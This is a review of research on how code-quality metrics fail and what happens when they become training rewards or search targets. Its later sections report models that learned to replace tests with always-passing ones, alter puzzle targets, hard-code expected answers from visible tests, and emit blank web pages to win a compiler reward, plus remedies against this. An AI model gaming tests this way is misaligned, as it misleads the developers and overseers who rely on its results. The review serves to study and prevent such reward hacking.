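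Similarity scores may be better at measuring how much editing a program needs than whether it is correct. Zhou and colleagues proposed CodeBERTScore, which compares tokens by the vectors a trained model assigns them. Naik found a correlation of only 0.16 between CodeBERTScore and correctness on single programs, but a τ of 0.72 with how closely the text matched the reference solution.

Anyone who uses a score to pick the best of several programs, or to reward programs one at a time in training, has to rely on the weaker relationship for single programs. (A later section covers models trained on similarity.)

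### What passing tests leaves out

Tests replaced similarity scores because they check what a program does and accept a correct solution however it is written. They take more work to use, since someone has to write them and running unknown code is risky without a sandbox. Faulty tests also introduce errors, which a later section covers. Even a program that passes all its tests may be insecure, slow or hard to change.

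Few studies check whether improving one quality of generated code makes another worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 of them measured any quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve.

Security is the clearest case of code scoring well despite a serious flaw. Functional tests use the inputs that ordinary users would send, so they can miss the unplanned inputs that an attacker looks for. Suppose a login page builds its database query by pasting in whatever the user types as a name. The page passes its tests because it works for every normal name, but an attacker can type a database command instead.

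BaxBench tests for security flaws by attacking the web back ends that models write. According to Kadam, the attacks succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs. In SusVibes, which gives coding agents tasks from real repositories, most of the working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

Kadam also ran current models on SusVibes and found that the leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten. That figure is a share of all tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the BaxBench figure, which is a share of correct programs. Across thirteen current models, security and maintainability improved with general capability, but efficiency did not. This is partial evidence against the idea that a quality missing from the score must get worse as models improve on the score. Security seems to have improved along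 with correctness, though from a low starting point.

Other problems appear only when someone has to build on the code. Most benchmarks end once the tests pass, so they don't penalize confusing code. SlopCodeBench instead requires agents to extend their own solutions repeatedly. Kadam reports that the code became more verbose and its structure decayed in most runs. Compared with the code in 473 open-source Python repositories, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and scored twice as high on the measure of structural decay. Asking the agents for better quality made their initial code cleaner but didn't slow the decline.

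### Would maintainers accept the code?

To find out what tests miss, the evaluation group METR showed project maintainers code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They treated the patches as *pull requests* (PRs), which are proposed changes that other developers review before merging them into a project. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

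Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' test results, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

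The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. If the true acceptance rate for human patches were anywhere between about 55% and 81%, the gap would still be large, at roughly 16 to 30 points.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. Only the first reason concerns quality beyond correctness, since the other two are functional faults that the tests missed.

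Better test results did not always mean better code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. Much of the improvement came from patches that now passed the tests but failed on code quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality. METR found weak evidence that test results were rising faster than acceptance, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference shrank to an insignificant 4.1 points when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

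METR favoured the models in some ways, by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to expect new tests. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests, which seems safe, since a check of failing patches for 27 issues found a valid patch for only one. The models were at a disadvantage in having a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally have. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and suggests that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model tested is also more than a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

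### Counting pull requests and releases

Managers inside a company rarely have a benchmark and tend to count activity instead. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company that turned such a count into a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

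The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. He and colleagues measured how developers' output changed after they began using AI tools, and compared this with the change over the same months among others at the firm whose AI use stayed the same. On their preferred estimate, AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data cannot show how much of it came from AI.

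A study by He and colleagues checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as Goodhart's law would suggest, and found the opposite. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Output rose when each developer took up AI and changed little at the date of the announcement, a pattern that is hard to explain as a reaction to pressure. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

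These checks are good evidence that developers didn't pad the count, but they are much weaker evidence of the extra code's value, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Larger pull requests are evidence that developers didn't split their work into more of them, but they may not contain more useful work if AI-written code is more verbose, as SlopCodeBench suggests.

Meanwhile, the firm's independent check on its code weakened. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. METR's study suggests that careful human review finds faults that tests miss, and this firm had less of it per pull request as the number of pull requests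 rose. Its merge rate stayed fairly steady, but that is weak evidence of steady quality because the standard for merging may have changed.

The signals after merging were mildly reassuring. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, and the firm's data do not show whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that they "cannot rule out quality costs", since many defects and most maintainability problems do not lead to a reversal.

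The gains look more modest when output is counted closer to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and measured output at several stages between writing code and publishing it. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

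| Measure of output | After adoption, as a multiple of the level before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager would report a seventeenfold gain by counting lines of code but only a 30% gain by counting releases. Lines of code are easier to produce with AI than releases are, and further from what a user receives.

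Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the work that people still do at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, which limits how much extra code can reach users. The effect could therefore shrink even if the code were perfect, because it would still have to wait for a reviewer. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because one release can contain a small correction or a year's work. The estimate for releases covers only developers who had published one in the weeks before they adopted the tool, and the data exclude private projects.

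Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to see whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. A growing share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse than earlier ones, or users may not have discovered them yet. It is not possible to tell which from counts of ratings and downloads.

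## What happens when a composite score becomes the training reward?

When developers use a score as a training reward, the model can start to write more of any kind of program that the score overrates. In experiments with small open models, this kind of training has led models to produce blank web pages or rewrite their own tests, but it has also modestly improved correctness.

### From a score to a changed model

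The training algorithm GRPO compares each program with the whole group that the model wrote for the same task. The result is the program's *advantage*:

advantage = (program's score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

An update makes programs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose one program in a group of eight passes all its tests and scores 1, while the other seven score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the passing program has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38.

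The model learns only from differences in score within the group. If all eight programs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. Designers add partial credit mainly so that the model can learn something from such groups.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) tested three open models on competitive programming problems, where a program must print exactly the right output, and found that full success was rare. The best model, DeepSeek-6.7B, wrote valid Python for 83.4% of the problems but passed every test on only 14.3%. The weakest, StarCoder2-7B, passed every test on 1.3%. About 60% of failures were wrong answers, and about 25% were programs that printed nothing, including some that had computed a result.

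### A reward for printing anything

Sijwali and Saha built a staged functional reward to give such near misses some credit. Their total reward is a weighted sum of this functional reward (0.6) and a security score (0.4) from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. The last column of the table shows the total for a program in which Bandit finds no problems.

| What the program does | Functional reward | Total reward |
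|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 | 0.40 |
| Parses but crashes | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Runs and prints anything | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Passes half the tests | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Passes all the tests | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A program that runs and prints a single irrelevant word earns a functional reward of 0.6. The following calculation, which is not an experimental result, shows how this could discourage difficult attempts. Suppose an ambitious program passes every test with probability p and otherwise crashes. Its average functional reward is

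p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p

Trying to solve the task gets a higher average reward than the 0.6 for printing a word only if the model's chance of success, p, is greater than 0.5. On a task that the model could solve 40% of the time, trying gets 0.52 on average, so printing a word gets a higher reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

Most failed programs in the benchmark printed something, so crashing is close to the worst case. If failures follow the benchmark's mix of wrong answers, missing output and crashes or timeouts, a failed attempt earns about 0.49 and the break-even probability falls to about 22%. That is still higher than DeepSeek-6.7B's overall success rate. A model could also wrap a serious attempt in an error handler that prints a default answer. This would earn 0.6 + 0.4p, more than either alternative, but rewarding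 it would train the model to write programs that hide errors.

Smaller steps would weaken the incentive. If a crash scored 0.02 and printing anything scored 0.06, the ambitious program would need only a 4% chance of success. This change would do little harm in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward when no program in the group passes.

The security score is also faulty because it does not require a program to parse. Bandit found no problems in any program that Sijwali and Saha evaluated, although between 40% and 85% of each model's programs did not parse. A program that cannot run therefore gets full marks for security and a total of 0.4. Ouyang and colleagues avoid this by giving credit for static analysis only to programs that parse.

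Sijwali and Saha's experiment was too small to show whether models exploit the staged reward. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested each version on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid Python for 12 of them, compared with 9 before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one problem, while the other versions passed none. Two other trained versions wrote valid Python for only 3 and 5 problems. Sijwali and Saha did not compare the staged reward with an all-or-nothing one, and they did not count programs that printed filler. The average total rewards they report, 0.40 and 0.41, also don't fit the staged scale, because 12 programs that parse would alone raise the average to at least 0.47.

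### Does partial credit produce better programs?

The share of tests passed is a simpler form of partial credit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* compares it with an all-or-nothing reward in otherwise identical training runs. The table gives results on new problems, in per cent. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs passes every test. RLOO is similar to GRPO. It compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

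| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, partial credit sped up early learning for the DeepSeek model, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching from partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward a third of the way through.

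The reason was that a higher score often did not mean a program was closer to being correct. There was no lack of different scores to learn from, since 77.5% of the groups whose programs did not all score the same contained at least three different scores. In one task, the program had to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied everything into a single enormous number and passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another used a more promising method but failed every test because of a logical error. Training on the share of tests passed favours the first attempt, even though its method is too slow to solve the task.

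To see how common this was, the researchers took 392 tasks on which no program in the group had passed every test. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, label each failed program as either a fixable version of a correct solution or a wrong approach. Both kinds were present in 318 tasks, and in 116 of those the best-scoring wrong approach beat the best-scoring fixable program. The researchers also applied a single training update and measured how it changed the probability of a known correct solution. The effects of different programs largely cancelled out, so the probability barely changed. Partial credit should have helped most on these tasks, because an all-or-nothing reward would have produced no update, but it gained little. However, the labels come from one model, and a task can have correct solutions that look nothing like the reference solution.

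In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) still chose partial credit because they expected faster learning, which is consistent with the early speed-up. Their reward is −2 if the code does not compile, 0 if it compiles but passes no tests, and otherwise five times the share of tests passed. Unlike in SecureCodeRL, printing output earns nothing by itself, so a program that compiles and attempts the problem never earns less than filler that fails every test.

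The tests used for training can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues generate theirs automatically and take the most common output of several candidate solutions as the right answer. When they checked 150 tasks by hand, 12.7% had incorrect answers, nearly all because of one fault, which they could then filter out. An error that lowers the score of every program in a group equally cancels out of the advantage, but one that matches a common mistake favors the programs that make it, so the model learns to make that mistake.

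### Rewards that don't run the program's tests

Compilers and linters take little compute to run, but they don't check whether a program does its job. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write web pages using React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. When only a compiler and a linter supplied the reward, the share of pages that compiled rose to about 74%, but the model learned to write pages that came out blank. One attempt at a crop-rotation planner had a heading and two labelled boxes for numbers, followed by strings of meaningless words. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking. The garbled text may also mean that training had damaged the model, but in either case the reward did not discourage it.

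Adding a judge model fixed the problem. The judge read each program's source code and scored it from 0 to 10 for validity, usefulness and likely appearance. With a fuller reward that included the judge, the same model's compile rate exceeded 90%, higher than when the reward used only compiler and linter results. The drawback is one extra model call per program, or 64 per training step in this set-up.

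A second judge, which scored a screenshot of the page, improved the appearance further but could destabilise training. When this judge also penalised individual lines of code for visual faults, the compile rate ended 23.6 percentage points below its peak. Reducing the weight of these penalties to a fifth cut the drop to 10.8 points. Having the judge score the screenshot before it was given the code cut the drop to 2 points. Most of these results come from single training runs. A judge model is also a proxy, and training can over-optimise it, as the curves measured by Gao and colleagues suggest.

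Ouyang and colleagues compared five rewards on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The *format* reward checks only that the answer contains some code, and the *syntax* reward checks that the code parses. The *similarity* reward measures how closely the program's text and structure match a reference solution. The *static analysis* reward uses the score from the Pylint analyser, and the *execution* reward is the share of tests the program passes. Two of the models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are *diffusion* models, which refine a whole program over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems not used in training.

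| Model | Before training | Format | Syntax | Similarity | Static analysis | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.915 |
| Seed-Coder | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| DiffuCoder | 0.652 | 0.622 | 0.494 | 0.689 | 0.677 | 0.591 |
| Dream-Coder | 0.701 | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.640 | 0.738 | 0.683 |

One problem is worth 0.006, so many of these differences amount to only a few problems. Training on similarity lowered the HumanEval scores of three models. It raised DiffuCoder's, which would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only HumanEval, but it nearly halved that model's score on the more recent problems in LiveCodeBench, from 0.134 to 0.071.

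Static analysis worked better as a reward here than it did with web pages. After training on it, three models solved slightly more HumanEval problems (one, four and six more), even though their reward didn't include test results. Qwen2.5-Coder solved five fewer. Static analysis may have worked better here because these models could already solve most of the problems, whereas the model that Yang and colleagues trained rarely produced a working page at first and had to learn how from the reward. Static analysis is also faster, since running tests roughly doubled the training time of the two models that write from left to right.

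### Gaming or interference?

The largest fall was in DiffuCoder's HumanEval score, which dropped from 0.652 to 0.476 (29 fewer problems solved) after Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the sum of a format reward and an execution reward. They suggest that the two rewards interfered with each other.

Part of the fall can be explained without interference or gaming, because each reward lowered the score on its own. The format reward alone reduced it to 0.622, and the execution reward alone reduced it to 0.591. If the two losses added up, the combined score would be 0.561. Interference or gaming would have to explain the remaining drop of 0.085, or 14 problems.

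Gaming the format reward seems an unlikely cause. Almost any answer that contains code earns it, and a bonus that every program in a group receives cancels out of the advantage. The model's score also rose from 0.590 to 0.616 on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with extra tests, which would be surprising if it had learned to write well-formatted code that did nothing. Gaming better explains the result when syntax was the only reward. Any program that parsed earned full marks, and DiffuCoder's score fell on all five benchmarks.

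Ouyang and colleagues have not established interference either. They did not inspect the programs for gaming, and they ran each configuration only once, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the gap. They also propose that diffusion models are more sensitive to the choice of reward, but the models also had different length limits in training. The diffusion models could write at most 256 tokens per answer, while the other two could write 2,048. Reading the failed programs would help distinguish gaming from interference. Neat programs that make no attempt at the task would indicate gaming, while serious attempts with mistakes would make interference more likely.

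Introducing the rewards one at a time recovered much of the lost performance. In these runs, the model moved to the next reward only after its average on the current one passed a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. DiffuCoder scored 0.585–0.646 on HumanEval, compared with 0.476–0.585 after training on sums of rewards, but still below its score before training. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.884–0.902, compared with 0.915 after training on execution alone. On this benchmark, a single well-chosen reward did better than the staged composite for both models.

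### How cheating starts

A model that can edit its own tests has a more direct way to raise its score. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures this exactly in a small environment. The model must combine given numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, such as 57. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test. Training rewards the model if the test passes, with a small extra reward for correct formatting. A separate check, which is not used in training, shows whether the answer solves the original puzzle. An answer that passes the test but fails this check counts as cheating.

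With reinforcement learning alone, six of the eight models improved at the puzzles and did not learn to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, found a way to cheat.

The results changed when Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models on 15,599 example answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these examples cheated. The researchers had followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed its test, so they also kept examples that passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated after this stage, but reinforcement learning then made cheating common. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated when trained without the examples, ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles and solved fewer of them as its cheating increased. Llama-3.1-8B still did not cheat after training on the examples.

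The examples affected how the models cheated as well as how often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the test with one that always passes. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was given no examples, left the test alone and changed the puzzle. When it could not reach the target of 57, it changed the target to 175, which it had reached.

In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 19% of puzzles when the share was 5%, and on roughly half when it was 10% or 20%. A larger share only made Llama-3.2-3B start cheating sooner, and its rate reached about 80% in every case.

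### Cheating on other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval. Each problem came with up to three visible tests, and the researchers held out the rest. A program can pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones because of a bug, without any cheating. One model's program for adding up time intervals, for instance, mishandled overlapping intervals, which none of the visible tests included. The researchers therefore used a judge model to look for programs that copied expected answers from the visible tests or returned a fixed value to satisfy them. The judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

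Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it reached 17%. On harder problems from the website LeetCode, the rates were between 10% and 14%. The puzzles had taught the models to tamper with tests, but here they wrote the expected answers into their programs, so they had learned something more general than one trick. However, the new tasks resembled the puzzles in using the same two-file layout and stating that the model's reward depended on passing the test.

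Wu and colleagues got a more reassuring result on LiveCodeBench. They inspected 700 programs from their trained model and found signs of cheating in 60. Of these, 56 contained the answers to the sample inputs shown in the task, and four printed a constant or a crude guess. Cheating added almost nothing to the benchmark score, because 59 of the 60 failed every held-out test and the other also contained a correct general solution. Their figures are not entirely consistent, though, because they count 566 of the 700 programs (81%) as passing but report average scores of only 56% to 63% for their trained models on the same benchmark.

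The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Khalifa and colleagues counted cheating among programs that passed the visible tests, while Wu and colleagues checked whether cheating programs passed the held-out ones. A model can cheat often without raising its score on a benchmark that uses held-out tests, but a user who has only the sample inputs would see the cheating programs succeed. Wu and colleagues also inspected benchmark answers, not programs written during training, so their count does not show how much reward cheating earned during training.

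### Preventing cheating

Of the remedies Khalifa and colleagues tried, removing the cheating examples before any training worked best. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles. This remedy requires a reliable check of every example, but only once.

They also tried a penalty during reinforcement learning. An honest solution earned 1, a failed attempt 0, and a cheating answer 1 − d, where d was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Cheating still earned more than failing, an incentive similar to the one in SecureCodeRL's staged reward. An honest attempt earns more on average than cheating only if its chance of success exceeds 1 − d, which is 75% for the smallest penalty and 25% for the largest. Even so, all three penalties brought cheating below 20% while the model continued to improve at the puzzles. The largest penalty also reduced the cheating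 that carried over to HumanEval, from 38% to 15%, and to LeetCode, from 14% to 3%. A gate that gave cheating answers zero would remove the incentive completely if it caught all of them.

Instructions in the prompt took fewer resources but did more damage to the model's puzzle solving. Telling the model not to modify the test stopped the cheating quickly, but the share of puzzles it solved settled near 40%, and with a stricter wording it solved none. Another method, *inoculation prompting*, uses an instruction during training that the model may exploit the loophole, and omits it afterwards. The model cheated almost constantly in training and hardly at all once the instruction was gone, but its ability to solve the puzzles dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

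In this environment, the model can cheat only by changing the test or the puzzle's numbers and target, all of which it should have left alone, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect cheating. Khalifa and colleagues also recommend making the test files read-only for the model. Neither measure would stop a model from copying the expected answers from the visible tests into its program, because doing so leaves the test files unchanged.

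## What happens when programs are searched for or selected by score?

A developer can also use a score to search for programs without changing the model. In the training that Khalifa and colleagues studied, models learned to cheat and went on to cheat on other tasks. A trick that raises the score during a search normally affects only the program returned. But the user receives that program, and a long search has many chances to find one that the score overrates.

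Best-of-n draws its candidates independently. The other common method is a loop in which an agent edits a program, measures it, and keeps the new version only if the score has improved. Each version builds on the highest-scoring one so far, so once the loop keeps an exploit, later versions inherit it.

In AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, a language model proposes changes to a program and an evaluator scores them. Google Cloud's advice page for users, *Reward hacking prevention*, warns that a search on a weighted sum of three sub-scores may improve only one and neglect the others. If the score subtracts a penalty for breaking a constraint, breaking it may still raise the total. With a penalty of 10 points, a version that gains 15 by breaking the constraint still scores 5 points higher. The page advises raising the penalty and, if that fails, telling the model that such solutions are invalid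 whatever their score. That instruction states a pass/fail requirement, which only the evaluator can enforce.

### Ten techniques at equal budgets

Many techniques for improving generated code spend extra model calls on planning, criticism or revision. They usually beat a single attempt, but making several plain attempts and keeping the best might do so too. In October 2026, Kadam compared ten techniques on four models, giving each the same budget of 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters. Kadam was the only author, and his employer, Cerby, funded the study.

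The best-of-n method in this study uses a composite score with a gate. It discards candidates that fail the visible tests and ranks the rest by a weighted count of the problems that three static analysers find. The *analyser loop* shows the model up to three findings from the same analysers in each round, asks for a revision, and keeps it if the visible tests still pass and there are fewer findings. Kadam also fine-tuned the two Gemma models in three ways, including reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the tests without any findings, and then applied best-of-n to the fine-tuned models as well.

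The table gives results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma. Each method had four calls, except for the single attempt.

| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines (lower is better) | Complexity per function (lower is better) | Judge model's rating (1–5) | Working and secure programs (%) | HumanEval+ pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 49.5 | 96.1 |
| Self-criticism and revision | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.21 | 48.0 | 85.0 |
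| Best-of-4 | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 55.4 | 94.0 |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 86.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, then best-of-4 | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 56.2 | 88.3 |

The analyser loop leaves about half as many issues as best-of-4. However, the tool that counts the issues uses reports from the same three analysers, so the issue count partly measures what the loop optimised. The loop has no clear lead in the other columns. Its differences from best-of-4 in complexity and security are within the margin of error, the judge rates its code half a point lower, and it solves fewer HumanEval+ problems. Reinforcement learning also reduces the issue count without a clear gain elsewhere.

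The results were much the same for the other models. On every model, the analyser loop left 7.5 to 10.5 fewer issues per 1,000 lines than best-of-4, but the judge rated its code lower. On four measures that the analysers do not compute, the loop was clearly better than best-of-4 in only one of 16 comparisons, and each kind of fine-tuning was clearly better in at most one of eight. Kadam also cites a user study of CORE, a tool that uses language models to fix problems found by an analyser. In that study, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the analyser.

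Best-of-n also improved measures it was not optimising. Best-of-4 raised the judge's rating by 0.31 to 0.74 points over a single attempt on all four models, and raised the share of working and secure programs on BaxBench by about seven points on the three open models. Quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a reviewer agent and retrieval of examples each failed to beat best-of-4 in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. One clearly beat best-of-n on its main target, though about two would be expected to do so by chance, and 22 were clearly worse.

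The same analysers helped more when used to choose programs than when used to give feedback. Causal Goodhart could explain this. Few findings may indicate that a program was written carefully, but removing findings does not make a program carefully written. Best-of-4 also applies only mild pressure, because it chooses among four programs that the model wrote without seeing the findings.

The comparison somewhat favours best-of-n. Kadam matched the number of calls, not the amount of text generated, and the iterative techniques often stopped early, using about 60% of their calls on average. The main judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was one of the models tested, although a judge from another company also rated the loop's code lower on three of the four models. Kadam and a colleague rated every technique within 0.19 points of best-of-4 on a five-point scale, which is within the margin of error. The HumanEval+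 losses also call for caution because they did not recur on contests held after the models' training data ended, a contrast covered in a later section.

### Feedback on complexity

An agent can also receive feedback while it is still writing. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured the functions that an agent had just changed and listed those with a *cyclomatic complexity* (the number of independent paths through a function) above 6. Control runs received the same general instructions at the same points but no measurements.

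The main outcome was *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = (sum of c√n over functions with c > 10) / (sum of c√n over all functions)

Here c is a function's complexity and n is its number of lines. The agent can lower erosion without making the program simpler. A function with ten yes-or-no decisions has a complexity of 11. If the agent splits it into two functions with five decisions each, each has a complexity of 6. If the program contains nothing else, erosion drops from 100% to zero, although the program still contains all ten decisions.

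Compared with the control runs, the feedback nearly eliminated erosion on SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend their own code. For GPT-6 Luna, erosion fell from 0.696 to about 0.004. On Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries from specifications, it fell by 49% to 86%, depending on the model. The effect was smaller on SWE-EVO, where agents update existing projects and most of the final code is not theirs.

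To test how much of the difference in erosion came from splitting functions, Chapados and colleagues merged functions that were used only once back into the code that called them, in both groups of runs. For three of the four models, only 8–18% of the difference remained on SlopCodeBench and 3–46% on Commit0. Merging undoes even the splits that make code easier to read, so the remaining difference probably understates the benefit. Total branching, which is harder to lower by splitting, fell by 14–21% on SlopCodeBench for the same three models. On Commit0 it hardly changed for two of them and fell by 16% for the third. The agents therefore simplified some code, but by much less than one would infer from the erosion figures.

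Giving agents reports on both complexity and test coverage did not clearly change any model's correctness on held-out tests. The average change on SlopCodeBench was −1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.1. A different statistical model and two ways of filling in missing results all gave a small loss with an interval that excluded zero, so the feedback may have slightly reduced correctness on that benchmark.

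In one control comparison, the general reminder alone lowered erosion by 0.383 for Claude Haiku 5.5 on SlopCodeBench, and adding the measurements lowered it by only another 0.045. Without the reminder group, the measurements would have appeared to produce the whole gain. In another comparison, reporting only test coverage raised erosion on SlopCodeBench for the other three models, so pressure on one quality made another worse.

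### Faster kernels that do not speed up training

Longer searches give an agent more opportunity to exploit a score. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR 2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues let agents using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 optimise programs against a public *proxy task*, then tested the results on a private *real task*. Each search ran for 100 steps, and at each step the agent proposed edits, ran the public evaluation and chose which candidates to develop further.

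One set consisted of 43 KernelBench tasks, where the goal was to write faster GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's basic operations on a graphics chip. The proxy was the kernel's speed on its own, and the real task was measured by how fast a full model trained with that kernel. The other set consisted of ten ALE-Bench problems, such as scheduling and packing. The proxy used a limited number of test cases, and the real task used the full hidden set.

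Across all the experiments, 73.8% of the KernelBench searches and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench searches improved the proxy without improving the real task. The table gives the rates for the basic search.

| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on kernels and the lowest on ALE-Bench, so these rates do not describe a general tendency of each model. The ALE-Bench figures are also imprecise because they come from ten problems.

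Zhao and colleagues call all these cases reward hacking, which is broader than the usual meaning. An edit can improve the proxy through a shortcut that defeats the purpose, such as turning off the gradient calculation a network needs to learn, or making a kernel work only for a narrow set of input sizes. But a genuine improvement can also fail the real test. Doubling the speed of an operation that takes 2% of training time speeds up training by only about 1%, which measurement noise could hide. The study does not separate the two kinds of case, so its rates measure how often the proxy misled the search, not how often an agent gamed it.

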